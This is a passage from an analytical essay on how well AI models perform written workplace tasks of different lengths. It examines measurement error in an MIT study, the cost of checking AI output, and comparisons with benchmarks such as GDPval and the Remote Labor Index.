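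But the 22 job families are large, averaging about 300 tasks each, and management alone has roughly 1,300 task instances. If models had suddenly mastered one in ten of a family's tasks and made no progress on the rest, the family's success rate would have risen by up to ten percentage points, which would look like a modest general improvement. A particular occupation within a family could also have changed abruptly. Comparing models from before and after January 2025 also doesn't show whether the gain arrived steadily or all at once.

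The study can't show whether a steep curve means sudden change, because each model answered a given task instance at most once. When an evaluator rejects an answer, the model might fail that instance every time, or it might have succeeded on another try.

Having the model answer each instance several times would distinguish the two cases. Suppose its average success rate is 60% and it answers each instance five times. If every instance has a 60% chance of success, all five answers will have the same result on only about 9% of instances. If the model always succeeds at some instances and always fails at the others, all five will have the same result on every instance. Several people would have to rate each answer, because disagreement between evaluators could otherwise look like inconsistency in the model.

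The researchers would then need to give the same instances to each new generation of models. If the number of accepted answers for an instance rose from one in five to two and then four, that instance would be part of a rising tide. A jump from none to all five between consecutive releases would be a small crashing wave, even if the average for the job family had hardly changed.

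## Whether the flat curve comes from AI or from the measurement

The study's central number, a slope of −0.27, also depends on evaluators. It relates one person's verdicts on five answers to their guess at how long the task would take, and mistakes in either can make a steep curve look flat. Mertens and colleagues tested several explanations of this kind, using as their benchmark a slope of −1.08, four times as steep, from their own fit of METR's data.

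### Errors in the estimated durations

If evaluators sometimes guess far too high and sometimes far too low about how long tasks take, the tasks with the longest estimates will include many shorter ones, which models complete more often than tasks that really are long. The tasks with the shortest estimates will include some long ones, which models complete less often. These errors bring the success rates at the two ends of the curve closer together and make the curve flatter.

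If the errors are random and unrelated to the true durations, the slope shrinks by a predictable amount:

observed slope ≈ true slope × V / (V + E)

The measured slope falls to a quarter of its true value when the variance (a measure of spread) of the errors in duration is three times the variance of the true durations, both on a logarithmic scale.

Mertens and colleagues ran a simulation to see how large the errors in the duration estimates would have to be to flatten the curve. They assumed a true slope of −1.08 and added random errors. The slope flattened to −0.27 only when the median error reached 5.5-fold. With errors that large, half of the estimates for a one-hour task would be below 11 minutes or above five and a half hours, which seems implausible for people who know the job.

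This test is too demanding, though. The researchers added their simulated errors to the durations that evaluators had reported, as if those were the true durations. If evaluators make errors, the reported durations already contain them, and the true durations vary less than the reported ones. The variance of the errors then needs to be only three quarters of the reported variance, rather than three times the reported variance as in the simulation. This halves the typical error on the logarithmic scale, so the median error needed falls from 5.5-fold to the square root of that, roughly 2.4-fold. With errors of that size, half of the estimates for a one-hour task would be below 25 minutes or above 2 hours 24 minutes.

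The table uses the same calculation to show the true slope that errors of different sizes would hide. The last column uses the first version's data, in which the middle 80% of estimated durations ran from 25 minutes to 30 hours.

| Median error | True slope behind −0.27 | True range of the middle 80% of durations |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.27 | 71-fold |
| 1.5-fold | −0.32 | 50-fold |
| 2-fold | −0.51 | 22-fold |
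| 2.4-fold | −1.08 | 8-fold |

An error of 2.4-fold would mean that most of the apparent variation in task length was guesswork, and that four fifths of the tasks would actually take between about 50 minutes and seven hours. That range seems too narrow for a collection that includes both restaurant checks and a nine-month training programme, although those examples come from the extremes. A median error of twofold is easier to believe, and would hide a slope of about −0.5.

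Errors of this size are quite possible when one person estimates the time for a scenario of at most 150 words. Kwa and colleagues compared estimates with real completion times for six problems from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of software bugs to fix. Contractors had placed four of the problems in the under-15-minute band, but METR's professionals took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes to complete them. The geometric mean of these times was 33 minutes, about eight times the 3.9 minutes that METR had assigned to the band. For the other two problems, in the one-to-four-hour band, the assigned two hours was close to the real average of about 2 hours 12 minutes.

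In that small sample, the estimates also exaggerated the difference between short and long tasks. The assigned times differed by a factor of 31, but the measured times differed by a factor of only 4. A success–duration curve would be about two and a half times flatter with the assigned times than with the measured times. Kwa and colleagues suspected that the same distortion helped produce an unusually short doubling time of around 70 days on SWE-bench Verified.

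Six software problems can't show how restaurant workers or managers estimate time. The contractors had also imagined an engineer with a few hours' experience of the code, while METR's professionals were new to it. But the example shows that systematic errors can also flatten the curve. *Rising Tides* similarly criticises two of the MIT study's published examples, calling the tutoring exercise underspecified for a 30-minute task and a week much too generous for the leadership programme. If evaluators generally underestimate short tasks and overestimate long ones, the true curve is steeper than the measured one. If they underestimate long tasks, the true curve is flatter.

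The same person estimates how long a task takes and judges the model's answers, so errors in the estimates may be related to the verdicts. For example, an experienced manager might estimate one hour for a plan and reject the model's version as superficial, while a newer manager might estimate five hours and be impressed by it. The data would then show a failure on a short task and a success on a long one. This pattern would flatten the curve more than random errors of the same size, and the simulation doesn't cover it.

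Most evaluators gave their estimates after reading the answers, which could distort the slope in either direction. Poor answers might make a task seem harder and longer, which would steepen the curve. The curve would flatten if long, elaborate answers earned good ratings while also making the task seem like more work.

In the first version, Mertens and colleagues checked whether it mattered if evaluators made their estimates before or after seeing an answer. The slope was −0.31 overall, −0.32 with only the estimates made afterwards and −0.30 with only those made beforehand. The last figure is difficult to interpret because its sample in the table is all 17,205 ratings, but according to the text only pilot participants, who supplied 2.2% of the data, made their estimates beforehand. Even a reliable comparison would not reveal errors that evaluators make whether or not they have seen an answer.

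### Short tasks, pooled models and answer order

Modern models almost never fail METR's 66 shortest tasks, which take a person no more than 30 seconds. An early version of GPT-4 succeeded at 98% of them but only 23% of METR's main set of longer tasks. A drop this large could make the whole curve steeper, and the MIT study has hardly any tasks this short.

When Mertens and colleagues removed the shortest tasks from METR's data, the slope changed only from −1.08 to −0.99. The missing tasks therefore account for about a tenth of the difference between the two studies. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's data doesn't explain much either, because it ends at about 30 minutes and only about one in ten durations in the MIT study's first version was below 25 minutes.

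Combining models of very different ability can also flatten a curve, as it did when the researchers pooled METR's models. But the models in the MIT study are too similar for this to matter much. By a standard approximation, pooling would flatten the curve fourfold only if a model one standard deviation above the average had around 700 times the average model's odds of success. On one-hour tasks in the first version, large models had only about 1.5 times the odds of small ones. The curves for single models confirm this, since nearly all are about as flat as the pooled curve.

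Differences in strictness between evaluators, and in difficulty between tasks of the same length, flatten the curve just as differences between models do. The published margins of error suggest that this effect is modest. They are wider than they would be if all the ratings were independent, and the extra width implies a correlation of roughly 0.2 or less between ratings of the same instance. Variation on that scale would flatten the curve by at most about a fifth.

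The fixed order of the answers appears to have made the curve steeper. In the revised version, the slope is −0.36 for ratings collected in a fixed order and −0.24 for those in a random order. Even the steeper slope is only a third of −1.08. If the random-order data are more trustworthy, the pooled slope of −0.27 slightly overstates how much success falls with task length.

The change of order may not explain the gap, because the two sets of ratings come from different periods and the mix of tasks and evaluators could have changed. In the first version, the researchers tried to correct the earlier, fixed-order ratings by estimating how much each position raised or lowered a rating and adjusting for it. When they fitted the curve again, the slope barely changed, from −0.311 to −0.305. But the correction was the same for short and long tasks, so it could hardly have affected the slope.

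Each evaluator had up to 3,500 words of answers to read for an instance, and a tired reader may stop checking details. Presenting the answers in random order spreads this effect evenly across the models but does not remove it.

### Errors in the verdicts

In the first version of the paper, Mertens and colleagues acknowledged that judging only the final output may measure performance imperfectly. They expected the resulting noise to weaken the fit without materially biasing the estimates. Random errors in a continuous measurement, such as a weight, would have that effect, but random errors in yes-or-no verdicts bias the slope.

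Suppose a share p of the answers is really adequate. Evaluators accept a share a of the inadequate answers by mistake and reject a share r of the adequate ones. The success rate they report is

observed success = p × (1 − r) + (1 − p) × a = a + (1 − a − r) × p

If evaluators accept 20% of inadequate answers (a = 0.2) and reject 10% of adequate ones (r = 0.1), the observed share of adequate answers changes by only 1 − a − r = 0.7 times as much as the true share, p. A real drop from 70% to 50% would appear as a drop from 69% to 55%.

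In the study, success falls from 60% to about 53% when tasks are ten times longer. The table shows what the real fall would be at different error rates.

| Inadequate answers accepted | Adequate answers rejected | Factor | Real fall in success | True slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 60% to 53% | −0.27 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.8 | 62% to 54% | −0.34 |
| 30% | 10% | 0.6 | 50% to 39% | −0.45 |
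| 30% | 30% | 0.4 | 75% to 58% | −0.76 |
| 50% | 10% | 0.4 | 25% to 8% | −1.29 |

The observed success rate can't fall below a, because evaluators would accept that share of answers even if all of them were inadequate. For frontier models in mid-2024, the fitted success rate on tasks of about five days was 44%. If a is the same at every task length, it can't be much higher than 44%, so the last row is very unlikely. With a at 44% and r at 10%, the true slope would be about −0.7.

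Researchers usually estimate how often evaluators make mistakes by having several people judge the same answer. Mertens and colleagues report no measure of agreement between evaluators in either version, and almost every instance had only one evaluator. The few extra ratings would allow a first estimate of the error rate if they came from second evaluators who read the same answers.

METR's experience suggests that familiarity with the work matters a great deal. Kwa and colleagues had people score attempts to fix faults in METR's own software. The software maintainers' scores correlated at 88% to 91%. Outside contractors' scores correlated at only 50% to 60%, although they spent an average of eight minutes on each attempt and the maintainers spent three and a half. The MIT study's evaluators have experience of the occupation, but like the contractors, they don't know the particular workplace.

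If evaluators' verdicts correlate as strongly as the contractors' did, their mistakes would not hide a very steep curve. When evaluators make mistakes independently and about half of the answers are adequate, the correlation between two people's verdicts is roughly the square of the factor in the table. A correlation of 0.55 therefore means a factor of about 0.74, which would put the true slope at about −0.37. To hide a slope of −1.08, evaluators would have to accept about a third of the inadequate answers and reject about a third of the adequate ones, and the correlation between their verdicts would then be less than 0.1.

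Evaluators can agree with each other and still be wrong. The faulty restaurant answer was neat and mostly right, and two evaluators who didn't work out the price of half a portion of calamari could easily both have accepted it.

Longer tasks give evaluators fewer ways to catch a mistake like this. In the four-hour status presentation, one company system lists the project as 65% complete and another lists it as 58%, and the answer has to explain the difference. The scenario doesn't include the reason, so a model can suggest a plausible one, but the evaluator can't check it.

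The curve flattens much more if evaluators miss more mistakes on longer tasks than if their error rate is constant. Tired or generous grading, which *Rising Tides* suggested, would have this effect. In the invented figures below, evaluators reject 10% of adequate answers at every task length.

| Task duration | Really adequate | Inadequate answers accepted | Observed success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 70% | 11% | 66% |
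| 2.5 hours | 44% | 36% | 60% |
| 25 hours | 21% | 43% | 53% |

The true slope here is −1.08, but the observed slope is about −0.28. None of the error rates is absurd, and the observed success rates are close to those on the study's pooled curve.

The comparisons between models partly test this explanation. In the example, verdicts track quality less closely as tasks get longer, and the factor falls from 0.79 to 0.47, so real differences between good and bad models should be harder to see on long tasks. The advantage of larger models over smaller ones does narrow on long tasks, but the advantage of newer models over older ones is no smaller than on short tasks. With the error rates in the table, a constant real advantage in log-odds would appear to shrink by about half between 15-minute and 25-hour tasks.

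Newer models' advantage over older ones stays stable as tasks get longer, which is evidence against a large rise in undetected mistakes. Such a rise is still possible, because newer models might have improved most on long tasks and the evaluators' errors might have hidden the difference.

The curves are also flat at stricter thresholds, but that doesn't show whether the flatness comes from AI or from the measurement. In the first version, the slope was −0.30 for ratings of at least 8 and −0.23 for ratings of 9. If evaluators had merely been too generous with borderline answers, a stricter threshold should have produced a steeper curve. But a stricter threshold doesn't reliably exclude answers with mistakes the evaluators missed, because a well-written answer can still get a 9.

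### What the word limits do to long tasks

A person's estimate of four hours for the status presentation presumably includes making 10 to 12 slides. The models could write at most 700 words, about 58 to 70 per slide, and they delivered a web page of text. In the computer-training example, even the better answer left out the guide and the quiz, which someone running the session would have to write. The week-long scenario ends by asking the model to describe a programme design, so a plan is a legitimate answer, but the estimate of a week may still include the consultations and revisions needed before the firm could use the plan.

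In each case, the duration may be for the whole job, while the verdict is on a short document about it. If such documents take about the same effort to write whatever the job, the curve will be flat even if models are bad at long jobs.

A 700-word answer can also include only a limited number of the dependent steps that, in the paper's account of failure, make long tasks harder. A leadership programme can go wrong when a mentor leaves or a union objects to the selection criteria, and its later stages have to change. Writing the answer never requires the model to handle the consequences of its own early decisions.

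The real differences in effort would have to be small for this to explain the whole gap. In the first version, the longest of the middle 80% of estimated durations was 71 times the shortest. If the effort behind the answers rose steadily with these estimates but varied only by a factor of 2.9, for example from an hour and a half to a little over four hours, a true slope of −1.08 would appear as −0.27. This is possible for documents of similar length, but the restaurant checks are an exception because they take far less effort than a training plan.

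The cap could also have made the curve steeper. A week's work often needs more than 700 words, and an evaluator who expected full detail would mark the answer as incomplete. The study can't separate this effect from the advantage of only having to write a summary, because all the models had the same limit. Project-based tests avoid both problems because they require the finished files.

Unlike mistakes by evaluators, the limits don't make −0.27 wrong as a description of the exercises. Models may really write a short plan for a week's work almost as well as one for an hour's work. But the result would then be little evidence of whether they could do the week's work itself.

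### How much of the difference these explanations could cover

Answer order, pooling and the lack of very short tasks together explain little of the fourfold gap. Random mistakes in the verdicts explain more, but could not produce the whole gap unless evaluators hardly agreed with each other. Errors in the estimated task durations could produce it, but only if about three quarters of the variation in the estimates were noise.

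Smaller errors can combine to hide a much steeper slope, because each one flattens the measured slope further. If the durations had a median error of twofold, the measured slope of −0.27 would imply a true slope of −0.51. If evaluators also agreed only as well as METR's contractors, the true slope would be about −0.70. It would reach −1.08 if the estimates also exaggerated the differences between tasks, so that tasks estimated to be ten times apart in duration were really four or five times apart. The estimates for the six SWE-bench problems exaggerated the differences more than that. None of these errors is extreme, so a true slope of −1.08 remains possible.

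The benchmark of −1.08 is too shallow, however, if it comes from pooling METR's models. Single agents in METR's tests have slopes of around −2, compared with −0.31 for the MIT study's frontier models. Correcting the same three errors would steepen the MIT slope to about −1.2, still much shallower than METR's. Noise in METR's durations flattens its curves too, so correcting both studies would leave a larger gap than correcting only the MIT study.

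Some of the remaining difference probably comes from the kinds of tasks tested. Mertens and colleagues give this explanation more weight than the missing short tasks, because METR's problems mostly have definite right answers, while many written job tasks have several acceptable ones. The word limits partly support this explanation because they keep the chain of dependent steps short. But they also make it uncertain how flat the curve would stay if models had to finish the jobs that the scenarios describe. For the exercises themselves, a true slope between −0.3 and −0.7 fits the evidence better than −1.08, which would be right only if several errors ran in the same direction.

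Mistakes in the durations hardly affect the yearly gain of 0.41 in log-odds, because that gain is measured between older and newer models at the same estimated task length. Mistakes in the verdicts make the gain look smaller and the curve look flatter. If evaluators agreed only as well as METR's contractors did, the true yearly gain would be about 0.56, and a rise from 10% to 90% success would take about 8 years instead of 10.7.

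## What "minimally sufficient" work is worth

Even if the evaluators judged every answer correctly, a 60% success rate would measure only how often the models' answers met a particular standard. An employer would also need to know how demanding that standard is and what it costs to deal with the answers that don't meet it.

### The rating scale

Evaluators rated each answer from 1 to 9 by predicting how a hypothetical manager would judge it. The table shows what the ratings mean and how many answers received each one.

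| Rating | Meaning | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Not useful: most or all of it needs redoing | at most 10% |
| 4–6 | Useful after major, moderate or minor edits | at least 30% |
| 7 | Usable as delivered, minimally sufficient | 10% |
| 8 | Usable as delivered, average quality | 23% |
| 9 | Usable as delivered, superior quality | 27% |

The shares for ratings of 7 to 9 come from the revised version, in which 60% of answers were at least minimally sufficient, 49.7% were at least as good as an average worker's and 27% were superior. The split among the lower ratings comes from the first version, in which the tenth percentile rating was 4, so at most a tenth of answers scored 3 or less.

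"Minimally sufficient" is the lowest passing grade, and about five in six of the accepted answers scored above it, at 8 or 9. Most of the rejected answers still had some value, since at least three quarters of them needed only edits.

Oddly, evaluators gave more 9s than 8s and more 8s than 7s. Either the models often outdo an average worker at these exercises, or people give top marks easily. Ratings of some human-written answers would have helped settle this, but the evaluators saw only the models' work. For the same reason, nobody knows what share of workers' answers would have scored 7 or more.

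The imagined manager adds some uncertainty, because a real manager knows which client complained last month and may have to take the blame for a mistake. A manager can also approve work that is wrong, such as the neat restaurant bill that overcharges for calamari.

### What a higher standard changes

In the first version of the study, the frontier models of mid-2024 had a 50% time horizon of about three hours when an answer needed a score of 7, and nine minutes when it needed an 8.

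This twentyfold drop overstates the difference in quality because the success–duration curve is so flat. On the first version's curve for frontier models, making a task 20 times longer lowers the log-odds of success by about 0.5, which reduces a 50% success rate to 38%. An employer would notice that difference, but it is much smaller than a twentyfold drop in quality.

The revised version describes progress as "even faster" at higher quality. The horizon doubles every 2.7 months for ratings of 7 or more, every 2.4 months for 8 or more and every 1.6 months for 9. But progress is slower at higher quality when measured by how long the failure rate takes to halve, which is up to 2.8 years, 3.1 years and 4.5 years for the same three thresholds.

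The revised version's comparison of older and newer models helps explain the contradiction. The figures below, calculated from its fitted equations, are for tasks that take two and a half hours.

| Rating needed | Models before 2025 | Models from 2025 | Gain | Fall in the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or more | 55% | 64% | 9 points | 20% |
| 8 or more | 44% | 54% | 9 points | 17% |
| 9 | 22% | 30% | 8 points | 11% |

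The gain in percentage points is nearly the same at each standard. Failures are much more common when an answer must score a 9, so a similar gain removes a smaller share of them and the halving time is longer. The doubling time is shorter mainly because the curve for 9s is flatter, the distortion Mertens and colleagues warn about. In log-odds, newer models gained slightly more at the 9 standard (0.41, compared with 0.36 at the other two standards), but the difference is smaller than the standard error of either estimate, so "about as fast" would be a safer description than "even faster".

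### When acceptable work is enough

A low standard is appropriate for a lot of office work. A hotel's weekend schedule, for example, only needs to cover the shifts, follow the rules and make sense to the staff. A more polished schedule wouldn't get more rooms cleaned. People also often hand in work that is merely adequate, and their employers use it.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence for this view. In this OpenAI test, experts compare models' work on professional assignments with a human professional's. The researchers gave other experts a sample of the GPT-5 files that had lost the comparison, and the files were often still usable. The most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar", meaning that someone could use the file although the human's was better. In 23% of cases the new expert preferred the model's file. The new experts judged the file bad or catastrophic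 in about 29% of cases and catastrophic in about 3%, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and insults to customers.

Some work, however, can't be merely adequate. A bill with the wrong total is wrong even if the rest of it follows the instructions. And even where adequate work is enough, an employer with a 60% success rate doesn't know which answers to use without checking them, as the study's evaluators did by reading every answer. Work that is "usable without edits" still needs review, and the reviewer's time is part of the cost.

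### What checking costs

Consider a task that takes an hour by hand. A model's answer costs almost nothing, a worker needs 15 minutes to check it, the check finds every failure, and the worker then redoes each failed task from scratch. The average time per task is

checking time + (1 − success rate) × time by hand

| Success rate | Time with checking | Time saved | Longest check that still saves time |
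|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 39 minutes | 35% | 36 minutes |
| 90% | 21 minutes | 65% | 54 minutes |
| 99% | 15.6 minutes | 74% | 59 minutes |

The last column is based on the rule that the model saves time only if checking its work takes a smaller share of the by-hand time than its success rate. At a 60% success rate, the check has to take less than 60% as long as doing the task by hand. The restaurant bill takes five minutes to write, so the check would have to take less than three. It could easily take longer, because finding the mistake means redoing the trickiest part of the sum.

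Above a 90% success rate, better answers save little more time because most of the remaining time is spent checking. Going from 90% to 99% removes nine tenths of the failures but saves only about five minutes per task.

Patwardhan and colleagues made the same calculation with measured review times. Their tasks took an expert 404 minutes on average, and reviewing a model's work took 109 minutes, or 27% as long. They counted a model's file as a success only if it beat the human's.

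| Model | Success rate | Speed of the model alone | Speed with review and redoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 times an expert's | 0.87 times |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 times | 1.02 times |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 times | 1.08 times |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 times | 1.12 times |

An expert who used GPT-4o in this way would have been slower than one who ignored it. Using o4-mini, whose success rate was just above 27%, would have made little difference to speed. If experts had accepted 60% of GPT-5's files, the same formula would put their speed at about 1.5 times that of experts working without the model.

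These figures probably understate the benefit. The review time comes from graders who were comparing two or more pieces of work, so reading only one might take less time. Firms also often review people's work. If a supervisor spends 15 minutes reviewing each hour-long task, whether the model or a worker did it, and reviews it again if a worker has to redo it, the example becomes an average of 45 minutes with a 60% model, compared with 75 minutes without one.

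Assuming that every failure must be redone from scratch is also pessimistic. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), an independent researcher's study of how to measure the time AI saves, recalculates the GPT-5 result for every possible repair time. The resulting speed ranges from 1.12 to 3.56 times an unaided expert's. Even a model that never failed would reach only the upper figure, because the expert would still have to review everything.

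The MIT ratings suggest that the true value is well above the lower figure, since most rejected answers needed only edits. Suppose that in the one-hour example 30% of answers need half an hour of edits and 10% need a fresh start. The average time would then fall from 39 minutes to 30, which is half the original hour even though the model fails 40% of the time.

The potential savings are largest on long tasks. Models succeed at them almost as often as at short ones, each success replaces more work, and no answer in the study is longer than 700 words. If half the answers to a 40-hour task succeeded and each took two hours to check, the average time per task would fall to 22 hours. But two hours may not be enough to find out whether a plan for a nine-month training programme would work, and the plan may not replace the whole 40 hours.

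### When nobody finds the error

The employer could skip the check. Whether this makes sense depends on how much an error costs after the work goes out, including the time spent finding and fixing it. The table continues the one-hour example.

| Success rate | Average cost without checking, if an error costs 10 hours | Cost of an error above which checking pays |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4 hours | 1 hour 38 minutes |
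| 90% | 1 hour | 3 hours 30 minutes |
| 99% | 6 minutes | 26 hours |

At a 90% success rate, unchecked work takes as much time as doing the task by hand, once the time lost to errors is counted. At 60%, it takes four times as much. If an error wastes ten hours, checking is worthwhile until the success rate reaches about 97%, the top of the range that the researchers project for 2030. If it wastes a hundred hours, the figure is about 99.7%. According to Murray, the researchers expect near-perfect performance to take considerably longer, particularly where errors have serious consequences. Even if models improve just as quickly at such work, they would take longer to become usable without checking, because they need a higher success rate.

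Real checks also miss some failures. If the 15-minute check finds only 80% of them and each missed one adds ten hours, the average time per task at 60% success rises from 39 minutes to 82, longer than doing the task by hand. At 90% success, it is 32 minutes. This comparison slightly favors working by hand, because it assumes that people make no mistakes. If a worker gets one task in 20 wrong, working by hand averages 90 minutes, roughly the same as using the model at 60% success.

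Making repairs easier doesn't solve this problem. In the mathematical model in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), letting workers repair a faulty draft with 80% of the effort of starting again hardly changed the quality of their final work, because it helps only with errors they have already detected.

Lijo also worked out how long a worker should spend checking. If an existing error takes five minutes on average to find and ten to fix, and missing it wastes ten hours, the best check lasts about 19 minutes when the success rate is 60%. It lasts 12 minutes at 90% and less than one at 99%. In all three cases, just under 1% of the finished work still contains an error. With a better model, a sensible worker therefore finishes sooner, but the client sees no improvement in quality until errors become too rare to be worth looking for.

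The result depends on workers knowing how often the model fails. In the 90% case, if a worker believes the model fails a tenth as often as it does, timing the task will show a saving of about 12 minutes, but the worker will lose 33 minutes overall once the missed errors come to light.

Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer that checked short financial briefs written by another model. When the reviewer knew that 30% of the drafts contained a wrong figure, it caught every error. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it usually didn't check at all, and 22.5% of the finished briefs were wrong. The experiment used one AI model and 40 drafts, so it doesn't show how people would behave.

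### Evidence from real work

In an earlier experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, human consultants using AI were also faster and more often wrong. The researchers had picked a business problem that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants working without AI took an average of 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and some training in using it took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. Lijo calculates that using AI saved time overall only if correcting a wrong answer took less than about 48 minutes, which is longer than the whole task took without AI. The model is old and the problem was chosen to be difficult for it, but the consultants didn't recognise that GPT-4 was likely to get it wrong.

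Evidence on the time people spend correcting AI output is thin. In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced programmers complete 246 tasks, some with AI and some without. In Lijo's analysis of the data, programmers spent an average of 14.9 minutes fixing their code after a colleague reviewed it if they had been allowed to use AI, and 9.7 minutes if they hadn't, but the difference isn't statistically significant. Overall, the programmers were about 19% slower with AI. In a follow-up late that year, returning programmers were about 18% faster with AI, but only nine took part and METR warned that the sample might not be representative.

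Estimates of time saved can easily leave out fixes made after review, because that work often falls to someone else. *Queue &amp; AI* (2026), a theoretical study of how AI changes the flow of work in an organisation, concludes that average time savings can overstate the gain when errors pass review and have to be corrected later.

Axios objected to the MIT study's standard, arguing that "good enough" isn't the same as reliable, and pointed to a report on the shortage of nurses and doctors that the consulting firm Deloitte wrote for a Canadian province. According to Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, the report cited several studies that don't exist and attached real researchers' names to them. A manager who reads the report for its argument would probably pass it, because a false reference looks like a genuine one, but anyone who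 looked up the study would find the problem in minutes.

The report cost $1.6 million, and its consequences continued long after delivery. In August 2026, *Watchdog says it can't investigate Deloitte over use of AI* (Brake, 2026) described internal emails showing that Deloitte had helped the government write its response to a news outlet's investigation. Officials, journalists and a public watchdog all spent time on errors that a check of the references could have caught. We can't tell from this case how often this happens, because sound reports don't make the news.

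Checking can also be a waste. Lijo had Claude Haiku 5.5, a small current model, write 140 of the financial briefs, and it made no errors of its own. An AI reviewer that had no information about Haiku's record checked every figure in 20 of them and corrected nothing. Using the two models together cost 2.2 times as much as having a stronger model write the briefs alone, and took 3.2 times as long.

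An employer can only find out that checking is unnecessary by checking for a while. Even after 140 faultless briefs, the employer can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below 2.1%. In Lijo's example with the ten-hour error, checking stops being worthwhile when the error rate falls to about 0.85%. To be 95% confident that the rate is that low, the employer would need 352 faultless drafts in a row, all of the same kind of work.

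## How the study compares with other measures of AI at work

Every successful output in the MIT study is a piece of writing, but many jobs require other kinds of work product. A café that hires a graphic designer to make a menu expects a file it can send to a printer. A model that can only answer in text can write the wording, describe a layout or list instructions for the printer, but someone still has to make the menu.

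Graphic designers belong to the arts, design, entertainment, sports and media job family. In their revised results, Mertens and colleagues report a success rate of 57.4% and a slope of −0.18 for this family, based on 3,955 ratings. The family also includes journalists, musicians and sports coaches, so both figures combine very different kinds of work. At most, they describe the written part of a designer's job.

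Other researchers have tested models on finished files or whole projects. Some have estimated which tasks AI could speed up, or counted the tasks people already use it for, without testing models.

### GDPval: files compared with an expert's

For GDPval, the OpenAI test, Patwardhan and colleagues started with the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector, they picked the highest-earning occupations whose tasks are mostly digital, for a total of 44. Graphic designers aren't among them, but many of the test's tasks call for slide decks, diagrams and other designed documents.

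Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task includes a request, often with files to work from, and the professional's finished work. The published results come from 220 of these tasks, half of which take an expert five hours or more. Other experts in the same occupation ranked the unlabelled files, and each comparison took more than an hour on average. Pairs of experts agreed 71% of the time.

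Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models in the 2025 paper. Experts rated its work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for its own GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and models have improved a lot since.

The 2025 rates are lower than the MIT study's mainly because they reflect a higher standard. GPT-5 lost at most 61% of comparisons, and experts who re-examined a sample of the losing files judged about 29% of them bad or worse. If that sample was typical, at most 18% of GPT-5's work was unfit for use, so more than 80% was at least acceptable. The MIT study's fitted trend implies that frontier models of the same period would succeed at about 68% of five-hour exercises. "Acceptable" may allow for some editing, which the MIT standard does not, so the two tests give fairly similar results for office work.

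The two studies differ more on the effect of task length. In GDPval, models did best on tasks of under two hours, and their win rates declined steadily as tasks got longer. One possible reason is that GDPval compared models' work with experts' work, and an expert who spends a week on a report has more opportunity to outdo a model than one who spends an hour. The MIT evaluators saw no human work.

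Asking for files also exposes faults that a text answer can't have. More than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had serious formatting errors. When Patwardhan and colleagues told the model to turn each page into an image and inspect the image before submitting, the black squares disappeared, the share of faulty PowerPoint files fell to 64%, and the win rate rose by five percentage points.

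In another experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval's instructions to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find a figure in the files or how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, and had particular trouble working out the context. The MIT exercises contain all the information a model needs, but a designer, for example, often starts with a vague request. The MIT success rates are therefore probably too high for work in which finding out what the client wants is part of the task. GDPval's main results have the same weakness, because its normal instructions are complete and the model can't ask questions.

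The research firm SemiAnalysis objects to the way both studies choose their tasks. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that selecting fields by their share of GDP or by O*NET's categories is a mistake because AI's effects are so unevenly distributed. Their own test has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading, where they expect the best models to matter most. This is a sensible way to measure what the most expensive models are worth, but one could learn little from it about most workers, and the MIT researchers wanted to know how widely AI progress is spread.

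### The Remote Labor Index: whole freelance projects

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built a test from 240 complete commissioned projects, described in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). Most of the projects came from freelancers who had already done the work. Each includes a brief, the input files and the freelancer's finished version. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. The projects cover fields including graphic design, architecture, animation, audio editing and data analysis.

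One brief in the Remote Labor Index is for an advertisement for Skyline Tree Services. The client supplies a recorded voiceover and wants about 60 seconds of flat, two-dimensional animation. A written exercise could require a storyboard, but here an AI agent has to draw the scenes, animate them and match them to the recording.

Three people compare each result with the freelancer's version. The agent succeeds if most of them think its work is at least as good and that a reasonable client would accept it. Mazeika and colleagues report that the judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is easy to reach when nearly every project fails. Two judges who each passed 3% of projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time. Agents now succeed more often, so it matters much more whether judges agree about which projects deserve to pass.

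In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded at six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. Those six were cheaper than average, so Manus would have earned only 1.2% of the total fees. GPT-5 succeeded at 1.7% of the projects.

On the MIT trend, frontier models of that time would succeed at about 65% of written exercises that take as long as the median freelance project, so task length can't explain the gap. Strict judging explains only part of it, since about 36% of the agents' results were incomplete and 18% included corrupted files. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the brief called for eight minutes.

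The few successes were mostly in audio, images, writing and collecting data from the web. They included logos and advertisements, so agents could already do some graphic design commissions but could not yet do most architectural drawings.

The scores have since risen quickly.

| Model or agent | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | Mazeika and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | Center for AI Safety |
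| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | Anthropic |

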